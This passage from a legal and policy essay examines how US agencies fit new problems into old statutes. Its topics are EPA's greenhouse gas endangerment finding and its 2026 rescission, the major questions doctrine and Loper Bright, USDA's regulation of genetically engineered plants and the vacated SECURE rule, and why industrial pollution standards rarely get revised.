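EPA found that greenhouse gas pollution endangers health and welfare, and that emissions from new vehicles contribute to that pollution. It treated six long-lived gases as a single pollutant, as it already did with the many substances that make up particulate matter. It relied mainly on scientific assessments by the US Global Change Research Program, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the National Research Council, because these had gone through rigorous review and covered every step from emissions to harm. It also used temperature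 records from two federal agencies.

EPA concluded that warming would cause more deaths in heat waves, worsen ozone pollution, help some food- and water-borne diseases spread and make extreme weather more dangerous. Its welfare findings covered farming, forests, water supplies, coasts, energy infrastructure and wildlife. It found some favourable effects, including possible near-term gains for farms, but expected the long-term effects on agriculture to be bad.

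As evidence that vehicles contributed to greenhouse gas pollution, the EPA cited their share of emissions. In 2005 American vehicles emitted about 4 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases and 23 per cent of US emissions. Only China, the United States as a whole, Russia and India emitted more.

EPA did not estimate how many people would die or what concentration would be safe, and the law did not require it to. States and companies challenged the finding, but in 2012 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears most challenges to national rules, unanimously upheld it. The judges relied on the leaded-petrol decision in reasoning that a precautionary statute does not require certainty. The Supreme Court declined to review that part of the ruling.

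### Permits for small boilers

The finding obliged EPA to regulate vehicles, and it issued its first greenhouse gas standards for cars in 2010. EPA believed the standards also brought the gases into two permit programmes for fixed sources such as factories and power plants. One programme requires a permit to build a plant that could emit 250 tons a year of "any air pollutant", or 100 tons in certain listed industries. The other requires an operating permit for a plant that could emit 100 tons a year.

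Those thresholds suit pollutants such as sulphur dioxide, which only large plants emit in the hundreds of tons, but a big building's boiler can emit that much carbon dioxide. EPA calculated that applying them to greenhouse gases would raise construction permit applications from about 800 a year to nearly 82,000, and operating permits from fewer than 15,000 to about 6.1 million. The yearly cost of running the operating permit programme would rise from $62 million to $21 billion.

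EPA agreed that Congress could not have wanted this, so in 2010 it issued the Tailoring Rule, which raised the greenhouse gas threshold for new plants to 100,000 tons a year. The agency promised to consider lower thresholds later.

In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Supreme Court rejected this approach by five votes to four. Justice Scalia, now writing for the majority, accepted that greenhouse gases fall within the Act's general definition of "air pollutant", but held that the phrase can have a narrower meaning in a particular programme. EPA itself had long read it more narrowly in the permit programmes. Scalia reasoned that these programmes were not meant for greenhouse gases, because including them would require an absurd number of permits, and that EPA could not make its reading workable by replacing figures that Congress had written into the statute. He added that courts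 should be sceptical when an agency claims to discover in an old statute an "unheralded power" over a large part of the economy.

Justice Breyer, in dissent, thought that either the numerical threshold or the phrase "any air pollutant" needed an unwritten exception, and that the majority had chosen the wrong one. He would have read the threshold to exempt small sources, so that the Act could still be used to control a serious pollutant.

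The ruling only slightly reduced the greenhouse gas emissions that EPA could regulate through construction permits. The Court voted seven to two to let EPA require the best available controls on greenhouse gases at plants that already needed a permit because of other pollutants. Those plants produced about 83 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions from fixed sources, and the smaller sources that EPA could no longer regulate this way would have added only 3 per cent.

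### The Clean Power Plan and the major questions doctrine

EPA's next attempt relied on section 111(d), which covers existing plants and which the agency had used only a handful of times since 1970. Under this section, EPA identifies the "best system of emission reduction" that has been "adequately demonstrated", works out the emission limit a plant could meet with that system, and leaves the states to apply that limit.

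As described in the Supreme Court's *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), the Clean Power Plan of 2015 built its "system" from three measures: burning coal more efficiently, shifting electricity production from coal to natural gas, and shifting it from both to wind and solar. No existing coal plant could meet EPA's limits through its own improvements, so an owner would have to run the plant less, invest in cleaner generation or buy allowances from others. EPA projected that coal's share of the country's electricity would fall from 38 per cent in 2014 to 27 per cent in 2030.

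The Supreme Court suspended the plan in 2016, President Trump's EPA repealed it in 2019, and the D.C. Circuit threw out the repeal in 2021. The Supreme Court then ruled against the plan six to three. The O'Neill Institute's *Unpacking West Virginia v. EPA and Its Impact on Health Policy* points out that the plan had never taken effect and that the power industry had already met the plan's emissions goals.

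Chief Justice Roberts decided the case under the major questions doctrine. In "extraordinary cases", the "history and the breadth" of the authority an agency asserts, and its "economic and political significance", give a court reason to hesitate before concluding that Congress granted it. The agency must then point to "clear congressional authorization", and a merely plausible reading of the text is not enough.

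Roberts found several reasons to doubt that Congress had given EPA this power. EPA claimed to find it in a rarely used gap-filling provision. For four decades the agency had set limits based on how each plant could run more cleanly, but now it was deciding how the country should generate electricity, a subject on which it admitted having little expertise. Congress had also repeatedly rejected a similar trading scheme for carbon. Because Roberts considered the case extraordinary, he required clear authorisation, and he found the word "system" too vague to provide it. He left open whether EPA could ever look beyond measures at individual plants.

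The opinion does not tell judges how to weigh these factors, or whether one is enough. Policy Integrity, a think tank that studies regulation, reads the test as requiring both that the power be "unheralded" and that it transform the agency's authority. Justice Gorsuch, in a concurrence that Justice Alito joined, would treat a question as major if it is politically momentous, affects a large part of the economy or requires billions of dollars of spending, or intrudes on matters that belong to the states. To decide whether Congress had spoken clearly, he would consider the statute's age and the problem it was written to address. This gives some support to Adler and Walker, who complained that courts give little weight to a statute's age, but only two justices signed that opinion.

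Justice Kagan, dissenting with Justices Breyer and Sotomayor, thought "system" was broad because Congress wanted it to be. She argued that lawmakers know they cannot foresee every problem, so they give an expert agency the power to deal with problems as they arise, including big ones. In her view, the agencies in the earlier cases had strayed outside their field, as when the FDA claimed authority over tobacco, or had clashed with other laws. Limiting pollution from power plants, she thought, was EPA's ordinary work, and shifting generation was the cheapest way to do it. She noted that market forces had led the industry to meet the plan's target through the same kind of shift.

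Kagan is more persuasive about the word itself, since "system" in ordinary English easily covers a trading scheme. Roberts's strongest evidence is how EPA had used the provision since 1970. But that kind of evidence will count against almost any agency facing a new technology, because the agency cannot have regulated something that did not exist. Much therefore depends on whether judges look for novelty in the problem or in the tool. *Massachusetts* involved an old tool, a tailpipe standard, applied to a gas that was new to the Act, whereas in *West Virginia* the tool itself was new. An agency has a safer case when it applies an established kind of limit to a new hazard.

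### Loper Bright: who decides what a statute means

The *Chevron* doctrine of deference to agencies came from a 1984 Clean Air Act case, in which the Supreme Court upheld a looser definition of "stationary source" that EPA had adopted after a change of president.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), herring fishermen challenged a rule that made them pay for mandatory onboard observers, and the Court overruled *Chevron* by six votes to three. Roberts relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which tells courts to decide "all relevant questions of law". Judges may learn from an agency's view, especially a consistent one that dates from the time of the statute, but they must find the statute's best reading themselves, and that reading is fixed when Congress enacts the law.

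Agencies kept some discretion. Sometimes the best reading of a statute is that Congress left a choice to the agency, for instance by using a word like "appropriate" or "reasonable". The court then sets the limits of that choice and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. Courts still review agencies' findings of fact under a more deferential standard. Older rulings that relied on *Chevron* also stand unless there is a special reason to overturn them.

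| Question | What a court does | Example from the greenhouse gas cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do the statute's words cover this? | Decides for itself | Is carbon dioxide an "air pollutant"? |
| Is the claimed power a major one? | If so, demands clear authorisation | May EPA move the country from coal to gas? |
| Did Congress leave the agency a choice? | Fixes the limits, then checks the agency's reasoning | How serious must a danger be to "endanger"? |
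| Are the facts right? | Defers if the evidence reasonably supports them | Will warming cause more heat deaths? |

The categories overlap. Kagan, dissenting again, asked when a chain of amino acids is long enough to be a "protein", a word that helps decide which licensing scheme applies to a drug. That is formally a question of law, but most judges would need a biologist's help to answer it.

Two 2026 rulings fall under different rows of the table. The Department of Energy had used a 1935 law on electricity emergencies to order a Michigan coal plant to stay open. The court limited that power to immediate threats to the grid, excluding long-term planning, as the law firm Benesch reports in *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE's Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026). More than 40 similar orders may now be open to challenge. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, struck down EPA's restrictions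 on the solvent methylene chloride because the agency had misread the statute and also lacked substantial evidence, according to K&L Gates' *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA's Methylene-Chloride Risk-Management Rule Under TSCA* (2026). The ruling on the evidence suggests that courts' deference to agencies on facts has limits.

For an agency facing a new technology, the biggest change is probably that it is now harder to correct its own reading of the law. EPA changed its view of carbon dioxide in 2003 and again after 2007. Under *Chevron*, an agency could keep revising its reading of an ambiguous statute as it learned more or as presidents changed. Now the first court to rule on the statute's meaning may settle it until Congress amends the law or a higher court disagrees. If that lawsuit comes early, judges will decide how far the agency's authority extends before anyone knows what the technology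 will do. The agency can still revise its factual findings and any choice that Congress left to it, so it does well to rely on those where the statute allows.

### Rescinding the finding

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump told EPA to review the endangerment finding. EPA proposed to withdraw it that August and received about 572,000 comments. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), published on 18 February, withdrew the finding and repealed every greenhouse gas standard for cars and trucks.

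EPA's main argument has shifted from the term "air pollutant" to the term "air pollution". It now reads "air pollution" as pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, which excludes a gas that does harm by warming the whole planet. It also says the Act does not allow it to make a finding of danger without accompanying emission standards, or to combine danger from the whole world's emissions with a contribution from American vehicles in one finding. Separately, EPA argues that national climate policy is a major question that Congress never clearly authorized it to decide.

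Its remaining ground is that vehicle standards are futile. EPA modelled what would happen if every car and truck in the United States stopped emitting greenhouse gases altogether:

| Effect of ending all US vehicle emissions | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warming avoided | 0.013°C | 0.037°C |
| Sea level rise avoided | 0.09 cm | 1.40 cm |

Actual standards cover only new vehicles, so EPA estimated they would achieve perhaps half as much. It compared these figures with the 0.14°C variation in measured global temperature between 2016 and 2025 and called the benefit trivial.

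The proposal had also attacked the science, relying partly on a report by five scientists whom the Department of Energy had recruited as a Climate Working Group. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, a federal court ruled in January 2026 that the group had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires open meetings and a fair balance of views. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, had submitted a new report on the harm that greenhouse gases do in the United States. EPA dropped the scientific argument from the final rule and said that it was not relying on the group's work. It still has "concerns" about the 2009 analysis, but it has not found that the gases are safe.

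Opponents answer that *Massachusetts* already decided the main point. They argue that the Court would hardly have held carbon dioxide to be an air pollutant under section 202 if it thought the section had nothing to do with climate change. They also point out that the Act's definition of welfare mentions climate. EPA replies that the 2007 Court interpreted only "air pollutant" and never ordered it to regulate. That is literally true, since Stevens left the finding to EPA. But he told EPA to decide whether greenhouse gases contribute to climate change, which would be an odd instruction if the answer could not matter. *Loper Bright* does not obviously help EPA, because Stevens found the text clear and did not defer to anyone. EPA's better hope is that the Supreme Court will narrow or overrule *Massachusetts*. All five justices in the 2007 majority have since left the Court.

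The futility argument is weaker than it appears, because a small but lasting change in temperature can do harm even if variation from year to year makes it hard to detect. The same method would make almost any one industry in any one country look trivial, as EPA recognised in 2009 when it warned of a "tragedy of the commons". Stevens had also written that agencies may address a large problem in steps. He was discussing whether Massachusetts could sue, though, so a court could decide that the word "contribute", which the Act does not quantify, requires more.

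The costs are also in dispute. EPA says the repeal will save Americans more than $1.3 trillion. The Congressional Research Service notes that EPA's analysis found a net benefit in three of its four scenarios and left out the health effects of other pollutants. EPA had earlier found that the 2024 standards would themselves produce net benefits.

EPA could have withdrawn the finding on scientific grounds, but it would then have had to defend its evidence before a court that had upheld the opposite conclusion in 2012. A later administration could also have restored the finding with better evidence. If the courts instead accept that the Act does not cover climate change, the Harvard programme expects that future administrations will be unable to regulate greenhouse gases under it, whatever the evidence.

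### Where the litigation stands

Health and environmental groups, companies and a coalition of about two dozen states sued between February and April 2026, and the D.C. Circuit is hearing the cases together. In April some of the challengers also asked EPA to reconsider, arguing that it had relied on technical analysis, including its own climate modelling, that it did after the comment period closed.

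According to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA*, on 5 October the court denied a group of young people's request to suspend the rule and refused to pause the case while EPA considered the requests. It gave the parties 30 days to propose a format for their briefs, and by early December it had not ruled on the merits. Aspen Public Radio's *Aspen joins challenge of EPA greenhouse gas restrictions repeal* (2026) reports that the city council of Aspen, Colorado, voted in November to join a ski company's brief about lost snow. Car makers want the repeal to stand, at least for now. They told the court in June that bringing back the old standards would force them to take "drastic actions", such as restricting sales of petrol cars, according to Guillén's *Automakers urge court not to reinstate Biden climate standards* (2026).

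Only the vehicle standards depend directly on the 2009 finding, but EPA is extending its new reading to power plants. After *West Virginia*, it had returned to measures at individual plants, and in 2024 it required coal plants that planned to run beyond 2038 to capture 90 per cent of their carbon dioxide. Hassanein reports in *Split over EPA's proposal to drop greenhouse gas rules for power plants* that a partial repeal of those standards took effect in November 2026, and that EPA has proposed to drop the rest, arguing that it lacks authority to address global climate change. The attorneys general of 22 states oppose the proposal and those of 25 support it.

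## Genetically engineered organisms: fitting a new science into existing statutes

Courts are still deciding whether an old statute covers greenhouse gases, but the White House answered the same question for genetic engineering, the direct alteration of an organism's DNA, in 1986. It decided that existing laws covered the technology well enough and divided regulation among the agencies that administered those laws.

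In 1973, soon after researchers learned to join DNA from different organisms, a group of scientists wrote to the president of the National Academy of Sciences about possible dangers, according to the National Academies' *Governmental Regulation of Biotechnology*. By 1986 companies were working on vaccines and on crops that would resist insects or frost. That June, the White House predicted in a statement (Reagan Library, 1986) that biotechnology would become "a major industrial force".

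### The 1986 Coordinated Framework

In 1986, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology*. Officials reasoned that existing statutes could protect the public, and give companies certainty, sooner than Congress could pass new ones. They also relied on the principle that agencies should regulate a product according to its characteristics and risks, whatever process made it. The Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026) describes this principle as central to the framework. On this view, an engineered tomato raises the same questions as any other new tomato, and the agencies already know how to answer them.

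OSHA's *Biotechnology* (1986) applied the same logic to laboratories and factories. The agency concluded that biotechnology workers were already protected by its existing standards and its general duty clause, which requires employers to remove recognised serious hazards. Within weeks, some ecologists and microbiologists warned that the policy could let harmful products through without a full review.

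The Department of Agriculture (USDA) took responsibility for plant health, the EPA for pesticides and the FDA for the safety of food and animal feed. None of their main statutes mentioned engineered organisms, so each agency had to fit these organisms into a category Congress had written for something else.

| Agency | Existing legal category | What the agency put in it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| USDA | Plant pest | Crops that engineers made with the help of a pest |
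| EPA | Pesticide | Crops that make their own insecticide |
| EPA | New chemical substance | Microbes that combine DNA from different genera |
| FDA | New animal drug | Engineered DNA inside an animal |

The FDA's reading is the most surprising because it treats the DNA that engineers add to an animal as a drug. Its statute defines a drug to include articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body" of a person or animal, and the FDA reasoned that the added DNA does this. The developer therefore needs the same kind of approval as the maker of a veterinary medicine. In 2015 the agency used this power to approve a salmon that grows faster because it carries a growth hormone gene from another salmon species. This gives the FDA strong control over developers, who cannot sell an animal without approval. But Congress did not have animals that could escape and breed in mind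 when it wrote the drug provisions.

For food from engineered plants, by contrast, the FDA only offers developers a voluntary consultation, an approach it reaffirmed in 2024.

### How a crop becomes a possible plant pest

Within USDA, the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) administered a 1912 quarantine law and a 1957 law against plant pests, which are insects, microbes and other organisms that can injure plants. Corn is not a plant pest, but in the 1980s most engineers put new genes into crops with *Agrobacterium tumefaciens*, a soil bacterium that inserts its own DNA into plant cells and causes tumours. Engineers "disarm" the bacterium by removing the genes that cause disease, and add the genes they want to deliver.

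In 1987 APHIS wrote a rule that made this technique the trigger for regulation. The rule, reproduced in APHIS's *Movement of Certain Genetically Engineered Organisms* (2025), defines a "regulated article" as an engineered organism whose donor, recipient or carrier of DNA is a listed plant pest, or one that APHIS has reason to believe is a pest. *Agrobacterium* is on the list. According to the law firm Duane Morris's *Milk-Protein Soybeans And Fern-Derived Insect Resistance* (2026), the gene in insect-resistant Bt corn comes from another soil bacterium, which is not a plant pest, but the corn is still a regulated article because *Agrobacterium* delivered the gene.

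A developer needs a permit to ship a regulated article between states or plant it outdoors, although for familiar crops it need only notify APHIS. To have these controls lifted, the developer petitions APHIS with test data, including any unfavourable results, to show that the plant is unlikely to pose a greater pest risk than its unmodified counterpart. If APHIS agrees, it loses its authority over the plant and cannot keep some controls as a precaution.

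What triggers APHIS regulation can have little to do with what is new about a plant. For example, Mozza Foods has engineered soybeans to make cow's milk proteins, and its petition to APHIS was open for comment in late 2026. According to Duane Morris, the company says in its petition that APHIS regulates the soybean because disarmed *Agrobacterium* delivered the genes and because the plant contains short stretches of DNA from that bacterium and from a cauliflower virus. The FDA is responsible for the milk proteins, which would matter a great deal to someone with a milk allergy but are not part of that explanation.

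### Two foods that do not brown

In 2016 a gene-edited mushroom bypassed the rules for genetically modified crops because it was engineered without a plant pest. Cut mushrooms and apples turn brown because of an enzyme called polyphenol oxidase. Yinong Yang, a plant pathologist at Penn State, used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point, to delete some of the mushroom's genes for the enzyme. This reduced the enzyme's activity by about 30 per cent, according to Popular Science's *Gene-Edited Mushroom Bypasses GMO Food Crop Rules*.

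Yang asked APHIS whether the mushroom was a regulated article. In April 2016 the agency replied that it was not, because it contained no introduced genetic material and posed no threat as a plant pest (Agri-Pulse, 2016). Growers could therefore cultivate and sell it without USDA review. The mushroom was the first CRISPR-edited organism to get this answer, but about 30 organisms edited by other means had already avoided regulation in the same way.

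The Arctic apple also browns slowly because its developer suppressed the same enzyme. But the developer used *Agrobacterium* to insert the DNA that suppresses it, so the apple was a regulated article. The company petitioned APHIS in 2010 and received clearance in 2015. The apple carries added DNA, while the mushroom has only lost some of its own. Still, it is hard to see why that would make the apple more likely to harm other plants, which was what APHIS had to decide.

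APHIS answered a legal question about the mushroom through a procedure called "Am I Regulated?", in which staff compare a developer's description with the definition of a regulated article. Slides from APHIS's *BRS Stakeholder Meeting* (2026) describe the procedure as "not a risk assessment", and APHIS did not find the mushroom safer than the apple.

A mushroom that browns slowly raises little concern. But in 2011 APHIS had likewise declined to regulate a lawn grass, Kentucky bluegrass, engineered to survive the weedkiller glyphosate. Grass spreads by itself, and one that survives a common weedkiller could be a nuisance, but the developer had used no plant pest to make it.

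### Sixteen years to revise a rule

By then, Congress had given APHIS broader authority through the Plant Protection Act of 2000, which merged the older plant laws and widened the definition of a "noxious weed" to any plant that can directly or indirectly damage crops, livestock, public health or the environment. The definition applies regardless of how the plant was made. Unlike in most of the cases Freeman and Spence describe, Congress did update the statute, but the agency did not use its new power.

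APHIS tried several times to change its rules for engineered plants, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024). In 2004 it announced that it might regulate them as possible noxious weeds, and in 2005 USDA's inspector general urged it to do so. In 2008, after engineered genes had turned up in crops that were not supposed to contain them, Congress told APHIS to act on a list of lessons the agency itself had drawn up. APHIS proposed a rule that year, received more than 88,000 comments and withdrew the proposal in 2015. It proposed another rule in January 2017, received only 203 comments and withdrew it that November, citing concerns that it would hinder innovation.

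The third attempt succeeded in May 2020, when APHIS issued the SECURE (Sustainable, Ecological, Consistent, Uniform, Responsible, Efficient) rule, the first comprehensive revision of its regulations since 1987. Under this rule, APHIS looked at a plant's new trait and how the trait worked, rather than at whether a pest had been used to make the plant. It dropped its plan to use its authority over noxious weeds.

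The rule exempted plants that conventional breeding could have produced. It also exempted any combination of plant, trait and biochemical mechanism that APHIS had already reviewed and found harmless, as well as plants it had earlier declared unregulated. Developers could decide for themselves that a plant was exempt, and could ask APHIS to confirm it. For other plants, APHIS carried out a new kind of review to decide whether they needed continued oversight.

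USDA reported that its reviews under the revised process averaged about 41 days. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, objected that most engineered and gene-edited plants would now "escape any oversight". A grain trade association, which did not oppose biotechnology, worried that the lack of transparency would disrupt exports.

### Why the court struck SECURE down

Farm, food safety and pesticide groups sued, and on 2 December 2024 Judge James Donato vacated the whole rule because APHIS had reasoned badly on two points.

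The judge first objected to how APHIS had handled noxious weeds. Reading the statute for himself, as *Loper Bright* requires, he held that APHIS could choose whether to use its noxious-weed power, since the Act says that the Secretary "may" restrict such plants. But in 2017 APHIS had explained at length why its existing weed rules were inadequate. They define noxious weeds by botanical group, so an engineered plant counts as one only if its ordinary counterpart does too. APHIS had also warned that developers were increasingly engineering plants that were already weedy, and that harmful plants "may entirely escape regulation". In 2020 it kept the arrangement, said that the weed rules had worked well and did not mention its earlier concerns. The reasons its lawyers offered in court did not help, because a court considers only the reasons an agency gave when it acted.

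The second objection concerned APHIS's exemption for changes that conventional breeding could have produced. APHIS justified the exemption by saying that such changes had not led to pest problems. It relied partly on a 1989 National Research Council report, which considered conventionally bred plants "manageable by accepted standards". A 2002 National Academy of Sciences study, also in APHIS's files, had concluded that it was "not scientifically justified" to assume that all conventionally bred crops carry acceptable risks. APHIS did not address this conflict in the rule.

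The challengers also used the same 2002 study to attack the exemption for combinations that APHIS had already reviewed, but that argument failed. The study had found no scientific basis for letting any engineered crop skip a first review. This time APHIS had acknowledged the finding and explained that it disagreed because of 30 years of its own risk assessments. Donato applied the *State Farm* test to this loosening of controls and deferred to the agency's judgement. APHIS could therefore probably have kept the breeding exemption by discussing the study, and Donato wrote that it might still take the same position after properly considering the evidence.

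APHIS had argued in a single sentence that the court should strike down only the faulty parts, and Donato found that insufficient. But he let earlier decisions stand because developers had relied on them. According to the plaintiffs, at least 99 plants had received exemptions by then. Neither side asked him to reconsider, and he closed the case in January 2025.

### The old rules again

Since then the pre-2020 rules have applied, including the plant-pest trigger. In fiscal 2025 APHIS answered 69 "Am I Regulated?" inquiries in an average of 28 days, compared with a historical average of 190. In August 2026 it released a blight-tolerant American chestnut from regulation after finding it unlikely to pose a greater pest risk than an unmodified tree, according to Mondaq's *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered For Enhanced Blight Tolerance* (2026).

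APHIS also plans an "efficiency" rule that would exempt plants and microbes that EPA already regulates, and products that USDA has already cleared. It sent a version to OIRA in June 2026 but had not published it by early August (The National Law Review, *USDA's 2026 Unified Agenda Includes Biobased Product and Biotechnology Rulemakings*, 2026).

A larger change may follow. In May 2026, USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026) asked whether APHIS should stop distinguishing engineered organisms from conventional ones and regulate both under its ordinary plant pest rules. USDA wrote that decades of reviews had not revealed "a materially different or distinct set of risks". The Weed Science Society of America (2026), commenting under the same title, urged USDA to keep the separate rules until it had a comparably transparent and scientific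 framework to replace them.

### Product, process and risk

USDA's review of an engineered plant starts with how the plant was made. A plant comes under the rules only if someone engineered it, and then usually only if they used a plant pest. At a later stage, APHIS compares the plant with its unmodified counterpart. Defenders of the 1986 framework say that it regulates the product and not the process, but that is true only of this later stage. Breakthrough Journal's *Global Shifts in Plant Biotech Regulation* (2026) argues that regulators should treat engineered crops like any others, and it therefore regards the current USDA rules as something to escape.

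Both sides of this debate cite the 2002 Academy study. It found that genetic engineering "presents no new categories of risk" compared with conventional breeding, which supports treating the two alike. It also found that engineering was a useful and justifiable trigger for a first look. The findings are compatible if the trigger only selects which plants to examine and regulators then judge each plant by its traits. Under that approach, APHIS would have looked briefly at both the apple and the mushroom. Under Breakthrough's approach, it would have looked at neither unless the trait itself gave cause for concern. Examining only the apple is difficult to justify scientifically.

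The trigger also causes duplication. USDA reviews Bt corn as a possible pest while EPA reviews it as a pesticide. Under the current rules, a developer must petition for each new "transformation event" (a separate insertion of DNA), even if APHIS has already cleared the same gene in the same crop. These repeated petitions probably favour large companies. APHIS's figures show that major biotechnology firms filed 75 per cent of petitions between 1992 and 2020, whereas small and medium-sized firms made 80 per cent of requests for the review that replaced petitions under SECURE. Gene editing also became cheaper over those years, so the paperwork may explain only part of the shift.

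### What experience has taught

The other defence is that existing law let agencies start early and relax their controls as they learned. There is good evidence for this. APHIS amended its 1987 rule six times before 2020, and in 1993 it introduced notifications for familiar crops and petitions to leave the system. Its accumulated reviews persuaded Donato to accept the exemption for combinations it had already examined.

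The safety record is fairly reassuring. CEQ and OSTP, two White House offices, reported in an early assessment that no approved biotechnology product had caused significant environmental damage. In 2016 a National Academies committee found no substantiated evidence that food from engineered crops was less safe than other food, and no conclusive evidence that the crops had caused environmental problems. But it reported that weeds and insects resistant to the crops' defences had become a major problem for farmers.

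The clearest losses have been commercial. In 2006 traces of LibertyLink, an unapproved engineered rice, turned up in American rice supplies, and foreign buyers restricted imports. Bayer, which owned the rice, later agreed to pay farmers up to $750 million. In 2010 the Supreme Court accepted that a neighbour's engineered crop could injure growers of ordinary alfalfa, because they had to pay for testing and for uncontaminated seed. Such losses can occur even if the engineered plant is healthy and harmless to other plants, so the plant-pest test does not account for them.

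The good record also comes mostly from a narrow group of plants. APHIS noted in 2017 that most engineered plants had been farm crops, which are rarely weedy to begin with. Decades of experience with corn and soybeans provide weaker evidence about grasses, or about a chestnut that people hope will spread through forests. APHIS learns little about plants outside its rules because it cannot require their developers to report what happens in the field. Even the "Am I Regulated?" letters through which it learns that such plants exist are voluntary.

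## Industrial pollution standards: why rules fall behind the evidence

APHIS spent 16 years trying to replace its rules for engineered plants, and a court then brought the old ones back. EPA has the same task of updating old rules for industrial pollution, but on a much larger scale. Since the early 1970s, it has set more than a thousand numerical limits on what particular industries may release into the air and water.

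Most of these limits depend on what the best available equipment can achieve. Congress chose this approach in the Clean Air Act of 1970 and the Clean Water Act of 1972 because earlier programmes based on harm to health had largely failed. Nobody has to show how many people a given discharge will hurt, so EPA avoids the argument that OSHA lost over benzene. But the limits go out of date when equipment improves, so Congress told EPA to keep reviewing them.

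Blais and Wagner (2008), in *Emerging Science, Adaptive Regulation, and the Problem of Rulemaking Ruts*, found that EPA had seldom revised its industrial pollution standards. They argued that the way agencies make rules makes this predictable.

### Why an old rule is hard to change

Their argument starts with ossification. In 1946 Congress intended notice and comment to be quick, and asked agencies only for a "concise general statement" of their reasons. Seidenfeld recounts that Congress later required studies of the effects on the environment and on small businesses, on top of what courts and the White House demanded. The lawyer Donald Elliott was apparently the first to call the resulting slowdown ossification, at a conference in 1990.

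The main harm is the work that agencies leave undone. By April 1988 EPA had met only 15 of the 66 deadlines in the federal hazardous waste law. The car safety agency that lost the *State Farm* case largely stopped writing safety standards and turned to recalls.

Changing a rule takes at least as much work as writing one. The agency must go through notice and comment again, and judges start by presuming that the existing rule serves the statute best. The agency also cannot use guidance, its usual shortcut, to amend a binding rule. Blais and Wagner quote the law professor Richard Pierce, who thought the average health, safety or economic rule was probably useful for no more than a decade, but found that agencies rarely amend such rules.

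Tightening a limit also gets politically harder with time. When EPA first sets a limit for an industry, the companies disagree because any limit suits some plants better than others, and environmental groups are paying attention. A decade later, every company has bought equipment to meet the same limit and would have to pay for a stricter one. After years of running that equipment, the companies know more about it than EPA does, and EPA relies on them for data. They may also still have the alliances they formed in the first round.

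Environmental groups, meanwhile, have usually turned to other issues. The subject is technical, and a lawsuit over a missing revision is expensive, is hard to win, and brings none of the publicity that keeps members and donors happy. Blais and Wagner searched the internet for news stories about these standards and found none. EPA officials who reopen an old limit can therefore expect a long fight and little credit, so it makes sense for them to work on new rules.

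This is a rulemaking rut, though Blais and Wagner think some rules avoid one. A visible disaster such as Love Canal, the New York neighbourhood built on a chemical dump, can push officials to complete almost any procedure, and revisions may also succeed when both sides are strong. Ruts form when the new evidence is technical, each member of the public would benefit only slightly, and the opponents have plenty of money. Blais and Wagner add that when a rule in a rut changes, industry may be as likely to get it weakened as the public is to get it strengthened.

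### What EPA had revised by 2008

To test the idea, Blais and Wagner tracked revisions over 35 years to the Clean Water Act limits on industrial discharges and the Clean Air Act limits for new or substantially modified plants. They recorded every revision date listed in the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains the federal rules in force. They left out standards first issued in 2000 or later, along with changes that EPA made within a year of the previous version, most of which were minor fixes.

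| | Clean Water Act | Clean Air Act, new plants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standards that EPA had never revised | 72 per cent of 1,122 | About half |
| Average age of the current version | 22 years | 19 years |
| Industries in which no standard had changed | 13 of 45 | 23 of 59 |

The industries whose standards had not changed included coal mining and electroplating for water, and copper and lead smelting for air. Blais and Wagner had predicted that the water standards would do worse than the air standards. States and environmental groups pay more attention to air pollution, and an established company has less reason to resist a limit that applies only to new plants, since it may mostly burden a competitor.

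Even these figures make EPA's record look better than it is. Blais and Wagner read all 14 revisions to 11 of the air standards and found that ten were minor. One replaced "metric ton" with "megagram", and another corrected a converted figure from 0.018 to 0.017. Of the four that mattered more, one exempted some large gas turbines in rural areas after the industry petitioned for the exemption. None of the four seemed to follow from an improvement in pollution control. Eleven standards is a very small sample, though, and the selection was only "almost-random".

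Blais and Wagner admit a larger weakness. They had no easy way to measure how much pollution control had improved in thirty years, so they assumed it had improved enough to justify revisions. In support they mention the World Wide Web, hybrid cars and satellite navigation, none of which treats industrial waste water. They also argue that slow progress could result from the rut, since companies have little reason to develop better equipment if no rule will ever require it. That is plausible, but it means that either fast or slow progress would fit the theory. The study shows that the standards stayed the same, but not how many of them EPA should have changed.

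In other cases it is clearer that an agency knew its limits were inadequate. In the 1940s two scientists working for the Atomic Energy Commission reportedly settled on a workplace limit for beryllium, a toxic metal, during a taxi ride. OSHA adopted the limit in the early 1970s and did not replace it until 2017. OSHA also tried to update its limits for 428 air contaminants in one rule, but a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule. In 1993 the agency wrote that many of the old limits it would now have to enforce dated from before 1968 and did not protect workers well enough.

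Procedure cannot explain every delay, however. EPA can update entries in its database of chemical toxicity without making a rule, yet Blais and Wagner report that the database also lags behind the science. They are unsure why, although some critics blame pressure from industry and the White House.

### Air quality reviews every five years

By comparison, the national air quality standards limit the amounts of six common pollutants, including ozone and fine particles, in outdoor air. EPA bases them on evidence about health, and the Clean Air Act requires it to review each one every five years with advice from an independent committee of scientists. Any citizen can sue if EPA misses the deadline.

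Congress was much vaguer about the industrial standards. It told EPA to revise the water limits for new plants "from time to time". It required a review of the air limits for new plants every eight years, but EPA may skip a review it considers inappropriate. Blais and Wagner regard both duties as largely unenforceable in court.

The five-year reviews have produced changes, but seldom on schedule. EPA loosened its ozone standard in 1979, then tightened it in 1997, 2008 and 2015. Those gaps of 18, 11 and 7 years are longer than the five-year cycle, although they don't prove that EPA missed a deadline, because a review can properly end with no change. The right to sue made a clear difference for lead. EPA left its 1978 standard unchanged until a federal court ordered a review, and in 2008 it cut the limit to a tenth of the old level.

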